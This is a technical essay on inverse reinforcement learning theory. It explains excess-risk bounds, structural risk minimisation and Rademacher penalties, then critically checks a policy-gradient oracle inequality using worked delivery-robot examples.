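# Generalisation guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning: choosing a class of reward functions and bounding the excess risk

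## Background: learning a reward from behaviour, and what a generalisation guarantee is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL is useful where people can show what they want more easily than they can write it down, as in driving, manufacturing or work alongside robots. A simpler method, behavioural cloning, fits the expert's actions directly by supervised learning. But if the streets or the starting point change in a driving task, an algorithm can use the learned reward to plan again, while the cloned behaviour may be of little use.

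The designer of an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system has to choose a class of candidate reward functions before any data come in. Most IRL algorithms treat the reward as a weighted sum of given features and learn only the weights. Qu, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* that choosing the features is hard and depends on the designer's experience. A class that is too simple may not contain the right reward, while a rich class needs more demonstrations and far more computing. Statisticians have studied the same trade-off in prediction problems since the 1970s. Their main tool is the generalisation guarantee, a bound on how badly a function chosen using a finite sample can perform on new cases.

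### The decision problem and the expert

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a task with a sequence of choices. It has states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each state-action pair. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards received (many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor).

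Suppose an operator steers a delivery robot from a depot to a customer. The state is the robot's position and the time of day, morning or afternoon. At the depot the operator has two actions, the park path or the street, and the robot then follows the chosen route. The operator dislikes spending time and passing close to pedestrians, so a trip loses half a point for each minute it takes and half a point each time the robot passes close to a pedestrian.

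| Time | Route | Minutes | Close passes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Park | 6 | 2 | −4.0 |
| Morning | Street | 9 | 2 | −5.5 |
| Afternoon | Park | 6 | 8 | −7.0 |
| Afternoon | Street | 9 | 2 | −5.5 |

A demonstration is the log of one delivery, with its states and actions in order. The goal of IRL is to recover the two half-points from a set of demonstrations.

An optimal expert always takes the better route: the park in the morning, the street in the afternoon. Real people are less regular, and a single street delivery on a quiet morning would refute every reward that favours the park. Much of the literature therefore assumes a soft-optimal expert, who maximises the return plus a bonus, of weight $\beta$, for the entropy (the randomness) of the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the resulting policy in closed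 form. For finitely many actions it is the softmax

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\Big)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\beta)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the best attainable value after taking action $a$ in state $s$, later entropy bonuses included, and $V(s)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta=1$, the gap of 1.5 points sends the operator through the park on 82% of mornings and 18% of afternoons. As $\beta$ shrinks the choice approaches the optimal one, and as it grows the choice approaches a coin toss. Ten extra points for every completed delivery would change none of these percentages, and the same goes for many other alterations, so a log of behaviour is compatible with a whole set of rewards.

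### Choosing a loss when nobody has labelled the rewards

An image classifier trains on labelled pictures, and the natural loss is whether it predicts the right label. The equivalent data for IRL would be states and actions labelled with their true rewards, but the robot's log doesn't record rewards. It records actions, which are labels for a policy. We can't predict actions from a candidate reward without a model of how the expert chooses actions based on rewards, so choosing the loss is also a modelling decision.

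The problem does not arise in the same way when the reward is known. In *Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Joseph, Velez and Roy (2018) use a fixed dataset to choose among classes of policies, with the negative return as the loss.

IRL has four main options. Qu and colleagues use the size of the policy gradient, which is the derivative of the return with respect to the policy's parameters. It should be close to zero if the expert's policy is optimal for the reward, because no small change in the parameters would then raise the return. The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability that a soft-optimal expert with the candidate reward would have taken the logged actions. The worst-case return gap is the highest value that any policy could reach under the candidate reward, including the entropy bonus, minus the return of the demonstrations under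 the same reward. Regret is the true return that a planner loses by acting on the learned reward.

Regret is what most users care about, but nobody can compute it from the logs because it depends on the true reward. The other three quantities are substitutes, and each can mislead in a different way. For example, a reward of zero everywhere has a zero gradient under any policy, so Qu and colleagues need an extra constraint to rule it out.

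Once the loss $\ell(r;\tau)$ of a reward $r$ on a demonstration $\tau$ is in place, the remaining definitions carry over from prediction problems. The risk $L(r)$ is the expected loss over all the demonstrations that the expert might produce. The empirical risk is the average over the $n$ demonstrations in hand,

$$\hat L(r)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(r;\tau^i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation picks the reward $\hat r$ in the class $\mathcal R$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ observed deliveries. The excess risk, $L(\hat r)-\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r)$, is the difference between the expected loss of the learned reward and the lowest expected loss achievable within the class. We count whole deliveries rather than single steps because the usual theorems need independent draws, and the steps within a delivery depend on each other.

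### Two ways to lose

Suppose that an analyst forgets about pedestrians and considers only rewards of the form "minus $w$ per minute", with $w$ zero or positive. Under each such reward, the predicted split between park and street is the same at all hours. With as many mornings as afternoons, the operator takes the park half the time overall, so the best prediction in the class is an even split, which has a risk (expected negative log-likelihood) of 0.693. The operator's true reward has a risk of 0.475. The difference, 0.218, is the approximation error, and observing more deliveries would not reduce it.

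Now let the analyst have only 20 deliveries, 12 of which happened to go through the park. The fitted reward predicts the park 60% of the time, and its risk is 0.714. The additional 0.020 is the estimation error, which is the same thing as the excess risk within the class. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi (2000), in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, write the split in general form, with $L^*$ for the lowest risk of any function whatever:

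$$L(\hat r)-L^*=\underbrace{\Big(L(\hat r)-\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r)\Big)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\Big(\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r)-L^*\Big)}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

Bousquet notes in *Statistical Learning Theory* that only the estimation error depends on the data. A larger class usually lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error. (Qu and colleagues use these terms differently, tying "estimation error" to the empirical risk and "approximation error" to the complexity of the class.) Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call an IRL problem well-specified if some reward in the class reproduces the expert's distribution over trajectories, and misspecified if none does, as with the minutes-only class.

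The best reward in the minutes-only class has $w=0$, as if the operator did not care about time, when each minute actually lowers the operator's reward by half a point. The weight on minutes is wrong because the class leaves out the other feature. The reward fitted from 20 deliveries has a small positive $w$, so a planner that maximises it will always take the park and lose 1.5 points of the operator's true reward on each afternoon delivery. The planner incurs this regret even though the estimation error was tiny. An excess-risk guarantee bounds only the estimation error unless further argument connects it to the regret.

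### Measuring the size of a class

For a reward $r$ fixed before seeing the data, the empirical risk $\hat L(r)$ is an unbiased estimate of the true risk $L(r)$. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives $L(r)\le\hat L(r)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. But learning picks $r$ because its empirical risk is low, and among many candidates some will have low empirical risk by chance, so a guarantee for the chosen reward has to hold for every candidate at the same time.

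With such a uniform bound in hand the rest is short. If the empirical risk and the risk differ by at most $u$ for every reward in the class, and $r^*$ is the best reward in it, then

$$L(\hat r)\le\hat L(\hat r)+u\le\hat L(r^*)+u\le L(r^*)+2u.$$

The middle step uses only the fact that $\hat r$ minimises the empirical risk. So the excess risk is at most $2u$, and the remaining task is to find $u$.

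When the class is a finite list of $N$ rewards, we can allot each one $\delta/N$ of the permitted failure probability. The margin becomes $\sqrt{(\ln N+\ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$, which depends on $N$ only through its logarithm. This argument doesn't work when the weights are real numbers, as they usually are, because the class is then infinite.

Covering numbers extend the counting argument to infinite classes. The covering number of a class at accuracy $\varepsilon$ is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. If both of the operator's weights range from 0 to 1, a grid of 30 values for minutes and 60 for close passes is fine enough that every reward has a grid reward whose log-likelihood loss is within 0.1 of its own on every possible delivery. The covering number at that accuracy is therefore at most 1,800. The analyst can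 apply the counting argument to the 1,800 grid rewards and add $2\varepsilon$ for the rounding. Each further feature multiplies the size of the grid, so the logarithm of the covering number grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

Rademacher complexity takes another route. Toss a fair coin for each demonstration to get a sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$, and look for the reward whose losses correlate best with the signs, high on the plus days and low on the minus days. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average success of this search:

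$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(r;\tau^i)\Big].$$

Averaging over samples as well gives $\mathfrak R_n$. Because the signs are random, a class can fit them only by being flexible. A single fixed reward has $\mathfrak R_n = 0$, while a class that can produce any pattern of losses between 0 and 1 has $\mathfrak R_n = 1/2$, which makes the bound below useless. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, show how to bound the complexity of combined functions by that of the basis classes they combine, which is convenient for rewards built from features.

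The standard uniform bound is in the textbook by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar (2018), *Foundations of Machine Learning*, whose chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* has the full proof. For losses in $[0,1]$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward in the class satisfies

$$L(r)\le\hat L(r)+2\mathfrak R_n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A second version replaces $\mathfrak R_n$ with the empirical $\hat{\mathfrak R}_n$ and the last term with $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, so the right-hand side depends on the observed data.

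The proof bounds the largest gap $L(r)-\hat L(r)$ over the class. Replacing one demonstration changes this gap by at most $1/n$, so by McDiarmid's inequality the gap is close to its mean with high probability. To bound the mean, we draw a second, independent sample and replace the risk with the average loss on that sample. Swapping the $i$-th demonstrations of the two samples doesn't change their joint distribution, so we can multiply each difference in losses by a random sign without changing the expectation. Separating the terms from the two samples then bounds the mean by twice the Rademacher complexity.

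### Structural risk minimisation

So far the class was fixed. Vapnik's method of structural risk minimisation (SRM) starts from a sequence of growing classes $\mathcal R_1\subseteq\mathcal R_2\subseteq\dots$ and chooses the class and the reward together, by minimising the empirical risk plus a penalty for the size of the class. The older penalties used the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Koltchinskii (2001), in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, objects that these penalties must hold for the worst conceivable distribution and are often much too large for the actual one. He puts a data-driven quantity in their place,

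$$\mathrm{pen}(k)=2R_n(\mathcal R_k)+\frac{3t_k}{\sqrt n},$$

where $R_n$ is the best correlation with random signs, in absolute value and for a single round of coin tosses, and $t_k$ is a safety margin that the analyst sets for each class. His theorem, in the notation used here, is that the selected reward satisfies

$$L(\hat r)\le\inf_k\Big\{\inf_{r\in\mathcal R_k}L(r)+5\,\mathbb E\sup_{r\in\mathcal R_k}\big|\hat L(r)-L(r)\big|+\frac{6t_k+2}{\sqrt n}\Big\}$$

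with probability at least $1-2\sum_k\exp(-2t_k^2/3)$. Statisticians call a result of this form an oracle inequality. An oracle who knew the distribution could pick the class with the best balance between the first term, which carries the approximation error, and the other two, which pay for estimation. SRM does about as well without the oracle's knowledge.

The argument has the same shape as the short chain above. With high probability, the penalised empirical risk of the chosen reward is an upper bound on its true risk, whichever class it lies in. By construction, no other class has a lower penalised minimum, and in each class the empirical risk of the best reward is close to its true risk. The only new requirement is that the bounds hold for all the classes at once, which increases the margin only slightly. With $t_k=\sqrt{1.5\ln(4k^2/\delta)}$ the failure probabilities sum to less than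 $\delta$, and at $\delta=0.05$ the margin $t_k$ rises from 2.6 for the first class to only 4.5 for the hundredth. The proof does not use the nesting, so it holds for any countable collection of classes. The factor of 5 weakens the guarantee more, because the comparison is with an oracle penalised by five times the typical deviation.

To illustrate the method, suppose each weight in the robot problem can take only the ten values 0, 0.1, …, 0.9. The first class has a weight for minutes only (10 rewards), the second adds close passes (100), and the third adds four features unrelated to the operator's choices (1,000,000). We cap the log-likelihood loss at 6 and divide it by 6 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the lowest empirical risks are 0.116 and 0.079 for the first two classes, which equal their lowest true risks, and 0.075 for the third, which can fit a little noise. We use the counting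 margin as the penalty, with $\delta=0.05$ split equally among the three classes.

| Class | Empirical risk | Penalty, 50 deliveries | Sum | Penalty, 200 deliveries | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 0.116 | 0.253 | 0.369 | 0.126 | 0.242 |
| Minutes and passes | 0.079 | 0.295 | 0.374 | 0.147 | 0.226 |
| Six features | 0.075 | 0.423 | 0.498 | 0.212 | 0.287 |

Minimising empirical risk alone would select the six-feature class with either 50 or 200 deliveries. SRM selects the minutes-only class with 50 deliveries and the correct class with 200, and the switch happens somewhere between 60 and 70. The minutes-only class does not contain the operator's reward, but it is the right choice by SRM's criterion at 50 deliveries because adding the second feature would reduce the empirical risk by less than it would increase the complexity penalty.

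The result is much weaker as a certificate. A penalty can rank classes sensibly even when the bound for the chosen class is too loose to use. With 200 deliveries, the true risk is guaranteed to be at most 0.226, but a reward of zero everywhere, which predicts a coin toss, has a risk of 0.116. The bound for the correct class would fall below 0.116 only after about 3,300 deliveries. Rademacher complexity does not help here, because for 100 rewards and 200 deliveries Massart's lemma (the standard estimate for finite classes) bounds the complexity by 0.215, and the uniform bound then doubles it. Its advantage is that it also works for infinite classes, where bounds based on the number of rewards do not apply.

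Bartlett and colleagues prove that any reliable estimate of a fitted function's risk can be turned into a penalty, and that the resulting selection is as good as the estimate. The simplest such estimate comes from demonstrations that the analyst holds back from fitting. If 100 of the 200 deliveries go into a test set, the margin for comparing the three fitted rewards is 0.143, whatever the size of the classes they came from. This is clearly better than the 0.212 for the six-feature class, but hardly better than the 0.147 for the two-feature class. Holding back the test set also leaves only 100 deliveries to fit the weights.

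## Theory: structural risk minimisation with a policy-gradient loss

Structural risk minimisation (SRM) fits a reward in every candidate class before comparing the classes, so the loss should be quick to compute. With a likelihood or a worst-case return gap, each new candidate reward usually means solving the decision problem again. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization* (Pirotta and Restelli, 2016) avoids this by looking for the reward under which the expert's policy has the smallest gradient, which requires no planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Model based on Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023), a version of the model-selection paper mentioned above, turns the size of that gradient into a loss for SRM and proves an oracle inequality for it.

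### The policy gradient as a test of a reward

The expert's policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is a vector of adjustable parameters, and its return under the reward $r$ is $J(\theta,r)$. If the expert chose $\theta$ to maximise the return, then $\theta$ is a stationary point, where $\nabla_\theta J(\theta,r)=0$. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts $\theta$ until this gradient vanishes for a given $r$, whereas gradient-based IRL keeps the expert's $\theta$ and searches over $r$.

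Suppose the operator of the delivery robot also sets its speed once per trip. Let $a$ be the difference between the chosen speed and walking pace, and let $\theta$ be the value of $a$ the operator aims for. The operator aims for $\theta=0$ and misses by a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the reward $-a^2$, the expected return is $-\theta^2-1$, and its derivative is zero at $\theta=0$. Under the reward $-(a-1)^2$, the derivative at $\theta=0$ is 2. A slightly higher target would have increased the expected return under this second reward, so an operator who optimises the target cannot have been pursuing it.

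A zero gradient is necessary for optimality but not sufficient. The reward $+a^2$ also has zero gradient at $\theta=0$, where it makes the operator's target the worst possible one. *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli) deals with this by constructing the subspace of all rewards for which the gradient vanishes, then using second derivatives to find the one that most heavily penalises departures from the expert's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) does not require the expert to have finished optimising. It uses a sequence of policies from an agent that is still learning, and assumes that each update follows the gradient of the unknown reward.

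To estimate the gradient from logged behaviour, Qu and colleagues use REINFORCE, a standard estimator that needs only trajectories and the policy. For a trajectory $\tau$ with $T$ steps it is

$$g(r;\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,r(s_k,a_k),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, called the score, is the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make the logged action more likely. The inner sum is the discounted reward from that step onwards. Actions followed by high reward therefore push $\theta$ towards making them more common, and at an optimum the pushes from different trajectories cancel on average.

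Qu and colleagues print the derivative of $\pi_\theta$ where the standard formula has the derivative of $\log \pi_\theta$, called the score. The logarithm matters because the expert already samples each action with probability $\pi_\theta$. If the reward is 1 for either route, the return doesn't depend on the route taken, so its gradient is zero. But for the operator who takes the park on 82% of mornings, the printed formula averages to about 0.09. The formulas below use the score.

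### Structural return maximisation over policy classes

Joseph and colleagues had already applied SRM to sequential decisions, but they assume that the reward is known and choose among nested classes of policies $\Pi_1\subseteq\Pi_2\subseteq\dots$ by maximising a lower bound on the return. In one of their constructions, a policy is a weighted sum of radial basis functions (bumps centred on fixed points of the state space), and each successive class allows larger weights. The designer has to fix the sequence of classes before seeing any data, because otherwise the bound would not account for the choice.

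The main difficulty is that a log made under one policy does not show what another policy would have earned. Joseph and colleagues piece together artificial episodes from the logged transitions. Starting from the initial state, the algorithm takes the action that the candidate policy prescribes, finds the logged transition closest to that state and action, moves to the state where the transition ended, and repeats. It uses each logged transition only once. The estimated return then needs a correction for the mismatches, and the correction multiplies a mismatch at step $t$ (counting from zero) by

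$$L_\rho\sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1}\big[L_m(1+L_\pi)\big]^i,$$

where $L_\rho$, $L_m$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the reward, the dynamics and the policy can vary. If $L_\rho=L_m=1$ and $L_\pi=0.5$, a mismatch at the start of a 50-step episode counts more than a billion times. The assumptions are weak, as Joseph and colleagues emphasise, but over long horizons the resulting bound can be useless.

The derivation by Joseph and colleagues also has a gap. Their formula for estimating the Rademacher complexity gives a lower bound, but the penalty has to be an upper bound, so the guarantee on the return does not follow from the steps shown. Their simulations are still evidence that the principle can work. They tested the method on a one-dimensional stabilising task, an inverted pendulum and a camera that tracks an intruder, using training data from a random policy. With little data, it did better than maximising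 the estimated return over the largest class, which overfitted. On the one-dimensional task, it chose larger classes as the amount of data grew.

Choosing among rewards removes the need for artificial episodes, because the analyst can evaluate every candidate reward on the same expert trajectories. However, the analyst can no longer use the return as a loss.

### From the reward class to the loss class

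Qu and colleagues define the loss of a reward on a trajectory as $\ell(r;\tau)=h(g(r;\tau))$. The function $h$ can be any function with $h(0)=0$ that is Lipschitz with constant $K$, meaning that its value changes by at most $K$ times the change in the gradient $g$. In their simulations $h$ is the Euclidean norm, for which $K=1$. They take the expert's $\theta$ as known, and suggest estimating it by maximum likelihood if it is not. The theorem does not include the error from estimating $\theta$.

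The uniform bounds of statistical learning theory depend on the complexity of the class of losses, whereas the designer chooses a class of rewards. A lemma connects the two. Let $\hat{\mathfrak R}_k(\mathcal R_j)$ be the empirical Rademacher complexity of the rewards in class $j$, evaluated on the $n$ state-action pairs that the experts visited at step $k$. Let $\bar s_t$ be the largest norm of the score at step $t$ in the $n$ trajectories. According to the lemma, the empirical Rademacher complexity of the loss class is at most

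$$P_j=K\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,\bar s_t\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_k(\mathcal R_j).$$

The double sum appears because the reward at step $k$ enters the gradient once for every earlier decision, discounted by the distance between them. The proof first removes $h$ by a contraction argument, because a function with slope at most $K$ can increase the correlation with random signs by at most a factor of $K$. It then splits the gradient into its pairs $(t,k)$. A single reward shared by all the pairs cannot correlate better with the signs than rewards chosen separately for each pair, so the sum of the separate complexities is an upper bound. Finally, the proof replaces each score norm with the largest one.

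The algorithm is SRM as described above, with $2P_j$ as the penalty for each of the $C$ classes. If rewards are linear in their weights, so is $g$, and each fit is then a convex problem under the Euclidean norm.

### The theorem and its terms

Suppose that every reward takes values between $-B$ and $B$. The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the selected reward satisfies

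$$L(\hat r)\le\min_{1\le j\le C}\Big\{\inf_{r\in\mathcal R_j}L(r)+4P_j\Big\}+3KBW\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4(C+1)/\delta)}{2n}},$$

$$W=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big\|.$$

The term $4P_j$ accounts for the error from using a finite sample to choose a reward function within class $j$. As in Koltchinskii's theorem, the minimum over classes balances this term against the lowest risk in each class. The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample and grows only slowly with the number of classes.

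The product $KBW$ is the largest loss a trajectory can produce if $W$ is an upper bound over all trajectories. The paper does not specify which trajectory supplies the score norms, but the proof requires such a bound. A Gaussian policy has unbounded scores, so the analyst must also limit the range of states and actions.

If the rewards in a class are unbounded, Qu and colleagues clip them at $B$. But clipping the reward that minimises the objective may not give the minimiser among the clipped rewards. Linear rewards with suitably constrained weights don't need clipping.

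### Linear rewards

Write the usual weighted sum of features as $r(s,a)=\sum_{p=1}^{q}\omega_p\phi_p(s,a)$, with features $\phi_p$ and weights $\omega_p$, so that a class is a choice of features. If each weight has size at most $B_\omega$, and $\Phi_p(k)$ is the largest size of feature $p$ at step $k$ in the data, Qu and colleagues show that

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_k(\mathcal R_j)\le\frac{B_\omega}{\sqrt n}\sum_{p=1}^{q_j}\Phi_p(k).$$

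The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the weights from the randomly signed sum of features. The signs are independent, so the cross terms average to zero and a sum of $n$ signed values of feature $p$ has typical size at most $\Phi_p(k)\sqrt n$. Dividing by $n$ gives the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

The weights also need a fixed scale, because if some weights give a zero gradient, so does any multiple of them. The constraint that Qu and colleagues use to rule out the all-zero reward settles this too: the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. This simplex constraint also gives $B_\omega=1$ and keeps the rewards bounded. Substituting the result into the theorem turns the complexity term into

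$$4P_j=\frac{4K}{\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,\bar s_t\sum_{p=1}^{q_j}\Phi_p(k).$$

### How large the bound is

This example uses 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps, a discount factor of 0.9, five classes and 95% confidence, with $K$, $B$ and all the score norms equal to 1. The double sum $\sum_t\sum_{k\ge t}0.9^{k-t}$ is about 410, which is also the largest possible loss. The confidence term is about 68, and the complexity term is about 52 per unit of feature norm.

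With three features of unit norm, the selected reward could therefore have a risk 224 above the lowest in its class, which is more than half the range. Comparing 224 with the full range understates how large it is, because few rewards have a risk near the top. For example, a constant reward of 1 has an average loss of at most about 60 in this setting, because scores at different steps are uncorrelated. Reducing the possible excess risk from 224 to a tenth of the range would take about 30,000 trajectories.

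The long horizon causes much of this. With a single step, the double sum would be 1 instead of 410, although the margin would be the same fraction of the range. The number of trajectories needed to reach a given fraction depends on the features, the number of classes and the confidence level. As in the earlier example with 200 deliveries, the bound guarantees very little about the chosen reward.

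### Checking the proof

The confidence constant in the theorem is too small for the proof behind it. The proof splits the permitted deviation $\varepsilon$ into two halves and arrives at a failure probability of

$$4(C+1)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{18(KBW)^2}\Big).$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a constant of 6 where the theorem has 3. The confidence term in the example rises from 68 to 137.

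A companion result bounds $|L(r)-\hat L(r)|$ for all rewards in all $C$ classes at once, but the logarithm in the bound contains $4/\delta$. The proof treats each class separately, so covering all of them requires $4C/\delta$ instead. With five classes, this change raises the term containing the logarithm by about 17%.

The contraction step in the lemma is a more serious problem. Standard contraction applies to a function of one number, but the gradient is a vector with one entry per policy parameter. The proof replaces each score by its norm, which removes cancellations between steps. Suppose there is one trajectory with two steps, $\gamma=0$, and scores of $+1$ and $-1$. Suppose also that the class contains two rewards, one that equals 1 and then 0, and another that equals ½ at both steps. The gradients are 1 and 0, so the losses have a Rademacher complexity of ½. After the replacement,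 both rewards give a total of 1, so the complexity is 0. The proof's first inequality therefore fails, because it would require ½ to be at most 0.

The lemma's final bound happens to be correct in this case, and it holds whenever the policy has a single parameter. For several parameters, Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, supplies the missing tool. For a class of vector-valued functions $f$ and functions $h_i$ with Lipschitz constant $K$,

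$$\mathbb E\sup_f\sum_i\sigma_i h_i(f(x_i))\le\sqrt2\,K\,\mathbb E\sup_f\sum_{i,m}\sigma_{im}f_m(x_i),$$

where every coordinate $m$ of every observation has its own random sign. Applied to linear rewards, the inequality multiplies the penalty by $\sqrt2$. For general classes and a policy with $d$ parameters, the same route can cost a factor of up to $\sqrt{2d}$. Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *$\ell_{\infty}$ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, give an alternative for losses that depend on the largest entry of the gradient. Their bound is the complexity of the worst single coordinate times roughly $\sqrt d$.

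These corrections weaken the guarantee, but two improvements more than offset them. The proof uses a uniform bound over the class twice, once for the selected reward and once for the best reward in each class. The best reward does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality can replace the second uniform bound. This reduces the complexity term from $4P_j$ to $2P_j$ and the confidence constant from 6 to about 4.

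The other improvement comes from the simplex constraint. The linear bound adds up the features as if every weight could equal one at once, but the weights must sum to one. The reward that correlates best with the random signs therefore puts all its weight on a single feature. By Massart's lemma, $q$ features of norm at most $\Phi$ then give a complexity of at most $\Phi\sqrt{2\ln q/n}$ instead of $q\Phi/\sqrt n$. Moving from three features to five raises the original penalty by 67% and the sharper one by 21%, so the original penalty favours small classes more than necessary.

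The table shows the margins for three unit features, still with five classes and 95% confidence.

| Version of the bound | Complexity term | Confidence term | Total at 1,000 trajectories | Trajectories for a tenth of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 156 | 68 | 224 | 30,000 |
| With the corrected constant and vector contraction | 220 | 137 | 357 | 76,000 |
| With both improvements as well | 54 | 89 | 143 | 12,000 |

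So the oracle inequality survives in a somewhat different form. Whether it is worth having depends on the loss.

### Why the loss can prefer the wrong reward

The expert's reward makes the expected gradient zero. Qu and colleagues infer that one can find this reward by minimising the expected loss of single-trajectory gradients. But the gradients from single trajectories cancel only when we average them as vectors, and the norm removes their directions before the averaging. With the squared norm the consequence is easy to write down:

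$$\mathbb E\|g(r;\tau)\|^2=\|\mathbb E\,g(r;\tau)\|^2+\mathbb E\|g(r;\tau)-\mathbb E\,g(r;\tau)\|^2.$$

The first term on the right tests whether the expert is at a stationary point. The second measures the noise in the gradient. A reward that is small, or that varies in the right way, can reduce this second term without explaining the expert's behaviour any better.

Minimising the loss can lead to the wrong choice even with only two actions. Suppose the operator follows a one-parameter softmax policy and takes the park or the street with probability one half each. The score is $+\tfrac12$ for the park and $-\tfrac12$ for the street. Each reward in the class is a weighted sum of two features. The first has weight $w$ and equals 1 for both routes, and the second has weight $1-w$ and equals 1 for the park only. The reward is then 1 for the park and $w$ for the street.

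| Reward (park, street) | Norm of the mean gradient | Mean norm of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the reward with $w=1$ makes the operator's policy stationary, since the norm of the mean gradient is $(1-w)/4$. The expected loss, however, is $(1+w)/4$, which is lowest at $w=0$, where the park is worth 1 and the street 0. More data will not help, because the empirical risk is also lowest at $w=0$ in any sample with at least one street trip.

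The same thing happens in the speed example, which has no constant reward. This matters because a constant reward explains every policy, and one might argue that a good method should reject it. Let the two features be $-a^2$, the operator's actual reward, and $-\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, which favours a higher speed. The mean gradient is 0 for the actual reward and 1 for the other. The expected norms are about 1.60 and 1.20 respectively, so minimising the loss selects the wrong reward. It would select the right one if the second feature were $-(a-1)^2$, because that feature's expected norm would double to 2.39. The simplex constraint fixes the scale of the weights but not that of the features, so the result here depends on the units of the features. Subtracting the average reward before multiplying by the score, a common way to reduce noise in REINFORCE, lowers the loss of the actual reward from 1.60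 to 1.14, but not to zero.

The loss is not always misleading, and in Qu and colleagues' control simulation SRM usually selects the class with the right number of features. But the oracle inequality does not show whether the reward that minimises the risk is the right one. In the two-action example, it correctly guarantees a risk close to the minimum, but the wrong reward attains that minimum.

### Averaging the gradients before taking the norm

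The repair is to reverse the order of the two operations and minimise

$$\hat L_{\mathrm{avg}}(r)=\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(r;\tau^i)\Big\|,\qquad\text{an estimate of}\qquad L_{\mathrm{avg}}(r)=\|\mathbb E\,g(r;\tau)\|.$$

This is closer to the original idea of gradient-based IRL. *Learning to drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, formulates the method as minimising the squared norm of the gradient of the expected return. In the two-action example, the repaired loss is zero at $w=1$ when the two routes are equally common in the sample.

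The theorem no longer applies as it stands, because the new empirical risk is not an average of separate losses. What it needs instead is a bound on how far the average gradient can be from its expectation, for all rewards in the class at once. By the triangle inequality, the error in the norm is at most the norm of the error:

$$\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\big|\hat L_{\mathrm{avg}}(r)-L_{\mathrm{avg}}(r)\big|\le\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(r;\tau^i)-\mathbb E\,g(r;\tau)\Big\|.$$

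Symmetrisation with random signs then bounds the mean of the right-hand side by twice $\mathbb E\sup_r\|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i g(r;\tau^i)\|$. Contraction plays no part in this.

Maurer shows that the same quantity would not have worked for the original loss, disproving a natural conjecture that, up to a constant, it also controls classes in which the norm comes before the averaging. The counterexample uses $n$ perpendicular unit vectors and linear maps that can keep or delete each of them. For every pattern of signs, some map keeps exactly the vectors with a plus sign. Before dividing by $n$, the largest signed sum of norms therefore averages $n/2$, while the norm of the signed sum never exceeds $\sqrt n$. The ratio is at least $\sqrt n/2$, so no constant works for every $n$.

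With linear rewards the repaired bound is easy to compute. The average gradient is a weighted average of one gradient per feature, so under the simplex constraint its error is at most the largest error among the features. For features of size at most 1 and score norms of at most 1, McDiarmid's inequality and a union over $q$ features give

$$\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\big|\hat L_{\mathrm{avg}}(r)-L_{\mathrm{avg}}(r)\big|\le\frac{W}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{2\ln(q/\delta)}\Big)$$

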